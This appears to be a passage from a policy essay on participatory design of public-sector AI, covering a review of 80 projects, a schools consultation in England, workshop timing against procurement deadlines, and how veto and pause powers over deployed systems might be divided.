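*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 research papers about designing AI with the people it affects. It found that in most projects, researchers consulted people on details but kept the main decisions for themselves.

| What the 80 projects did | Number |
|---|---|
| Let participants shape the user interface | 80 |
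| Had project leaders choose the participants | 74 |
| Involved the same people more than once | 18 |
| Involved people in shaping the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Let participants influence the AI model itself | 8 |
| Involved community members throughout the project | 3 |
| Let participants rule out AI | 0 |

The zero is partly due to the reviewers including only papers that described the design of an AI system. A project whose participants persuaded the researchers not to use AI would probably have been left out. These were also research projects. A council buying finished software may offer people even less influence over its design, though it is freer to decide against using the software.

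The reviewers interviewed 12 of the papers' authors, who mostly wanted to do more but described being limited by deadlines, funding that ran out and company targets set from above. Often they could discuss with people how an organisation would deploy AI, but not whether it should. One admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. That may be true if the two hours come before the important decisions. But if the session covers only minor details, such as the colour of a warning message, it could be worse than nothing if the organisation later cites it as consent.

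By 2025 the evidence on outcomes was still thin. Saxena and colleagues wrote that there was "limited evidence" that participatory design leads to responsible AI. This was a judgement in a conference workshop proposal, not a new count, but several of them study participation in government AI and had good reason to cite successes.

The clearest reported success comes from English schools. In *AI Funders Conference*, Davies describes a lesson plan that the campaign group Connected by Data launched with England's Department for Education in October 2025. Classes learned about possible uses of AI in education from cards and worksheets, debated statements from the department and other pupils, and then recorded online whether they agreed.

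Davies reports that the results directly influenced new national safety expectations for AI products in schools. The department strengthened its prohibitions on tools that manipulate pupils' emotions to keep them engaged, pretend to be human, or drift into giving emotional and social advice, and these prohibitions are specific enough for suppliers to act on. Independent evaluators were also told that some teachers rethought their use of AI for marking or lesson planning after pupils talked about how much their relationships with teachers mattered.

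Davies works for Connected by Data, so this is an organiser's account of his own project. The department might have tightened its expectations without the classes, and a dated draft would help to settle that. But unlike many workshops, the project involved the department from the start, and the department was already preparing a document that the results could go into.

The other outcomes are less informative about AI deployment because the Danish workshops were about housing and the Snohomish council had not publicly responded to its assembly by early November. These cases are too few, and too dependent on who chose to write them up, to show how often workshops change a deployment.

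### Where results get lost

The most obvious problem is holding the workshop too late, which organisers can prevent by backcasting from the date the contract will be signed. If the home-care council wants to sign in January, it might need bids by October and a specification by July. A workshop in May leaves two months to draft the specification. A workshop in November can still affect how managers use the software, but suppliers will have set their prices by then, so the council will have to pay extra for any new requirement.

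A workshop held early can still fail if nobody has agreed to respond to its results. In the invented example, the care workers took their list to a committee that had promised them nothing. Before inviting anyone, the council could name the person who will reply, set a date for the reply, and commit to accepting, changing or rejecting each item with reasons. If no manager will make that commitment, the organisers will know before taking up anyone's time that the results may go unanswered.

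If a workshop produces a result as vague as "transparency", a busy official can add a paragraph to the website and consider the matter closed. Organisers usually spend the last half-hour on thanks and a questionnaire, but would do better to spend it on deciding who is responsible for acting on each result and what event should prompt them to act. They could also invite someone who writes contracts to join for the afternoon, as long as that person drafts what the group wants and doesn't tell it what's possible.

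Supplier contracts are harder to fix from inside one council. Cantwell-Corn points to a few large technology companies with the power to set terms, public bodies that can't switch supplier, and individual schools that have to negotiate complicated contracts alone. He also notes that the British government has signed agreements with AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, outside normal procurement. Such agreements may involve no tender for a workshop to influence.

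The TUC proposes that public bodies buy together. A supplier might refuse to let one small council limit location tracking but accept the same term from 40 councils. But that shared term would have to draw on 40 different workshops or, more likely, on one workshop whose results the other 39 councils copied.

### Should a rule travel, and who can overrule it?

Mushkani concludes from his Montréal work that another city should repeat the procedure with its own residents and not import the results. It should also decide who has the authority to revise, pause or end a system when local evidence goes against it. Repeating workshops costs money, and many demands recur, but a copied rule can fail in a new place. The home-care telephone rule, for example, would fail in a valley with no signal, where a client might need an alarm that works over a landline.

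Starting from nothing every time seems excessive, though. It doesn't take a new workshop to learn that people want to know when software has made a decision about them. Basic protections such as disclosure and appeal can reasonably carry over as a minimum, as the banking declaration's framework does, while each place decides on hours, languages and what counts as a serious mistake. A short local session could start with the borrowed rule and ask participants to think of a day when it would fail them. The claim of consent should never carry over, because eighteen people in one council area can't agree to tracking on behalf of care workers somewhere else.

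Even in its own community, a workshop has limited authority. Mushkani and colleagues' proposed veto would let affected people stop a system that they believe will harm them, which takes their objections more seriously than consultation does. But a small group that voters can't remove could also use the veto to block something many more people need. Mushkani's thesis divides the power among three bodies. A residents' panel could block a project at the planning stage if, for example, nobody had set limits on its use. Once a pilot was running, the panel could recommend suspending it. A committee of elected councillors would authorise the systems with the biggest effects, and an independent office would hear appeals.

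That division is sensible, except that a panel should be able to impose a short pause by itself, perhaps for 30 days, because a council that meets every other month may act too slowly to protect anyone. The council could then lift the pause by a public vote, with reasons. Pausing first is safer because a client's fortnight without medication can't be undone, whereas a short pause is easy to reverse if staff can still write the rota by hand.

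Experts should decide how to build the telephone queue, but not how long a frightened client should have to wait in it. The supplier can say what a demand would cost, but shouldn't be able to overrule anyone. Neither a workshop nor a council may take away someone's legal rights by a vote. If ten clients and relatives wanted to track their care workers on a map all day and eight care workers objected, the majority vote wouldn't make the tracking lawful.
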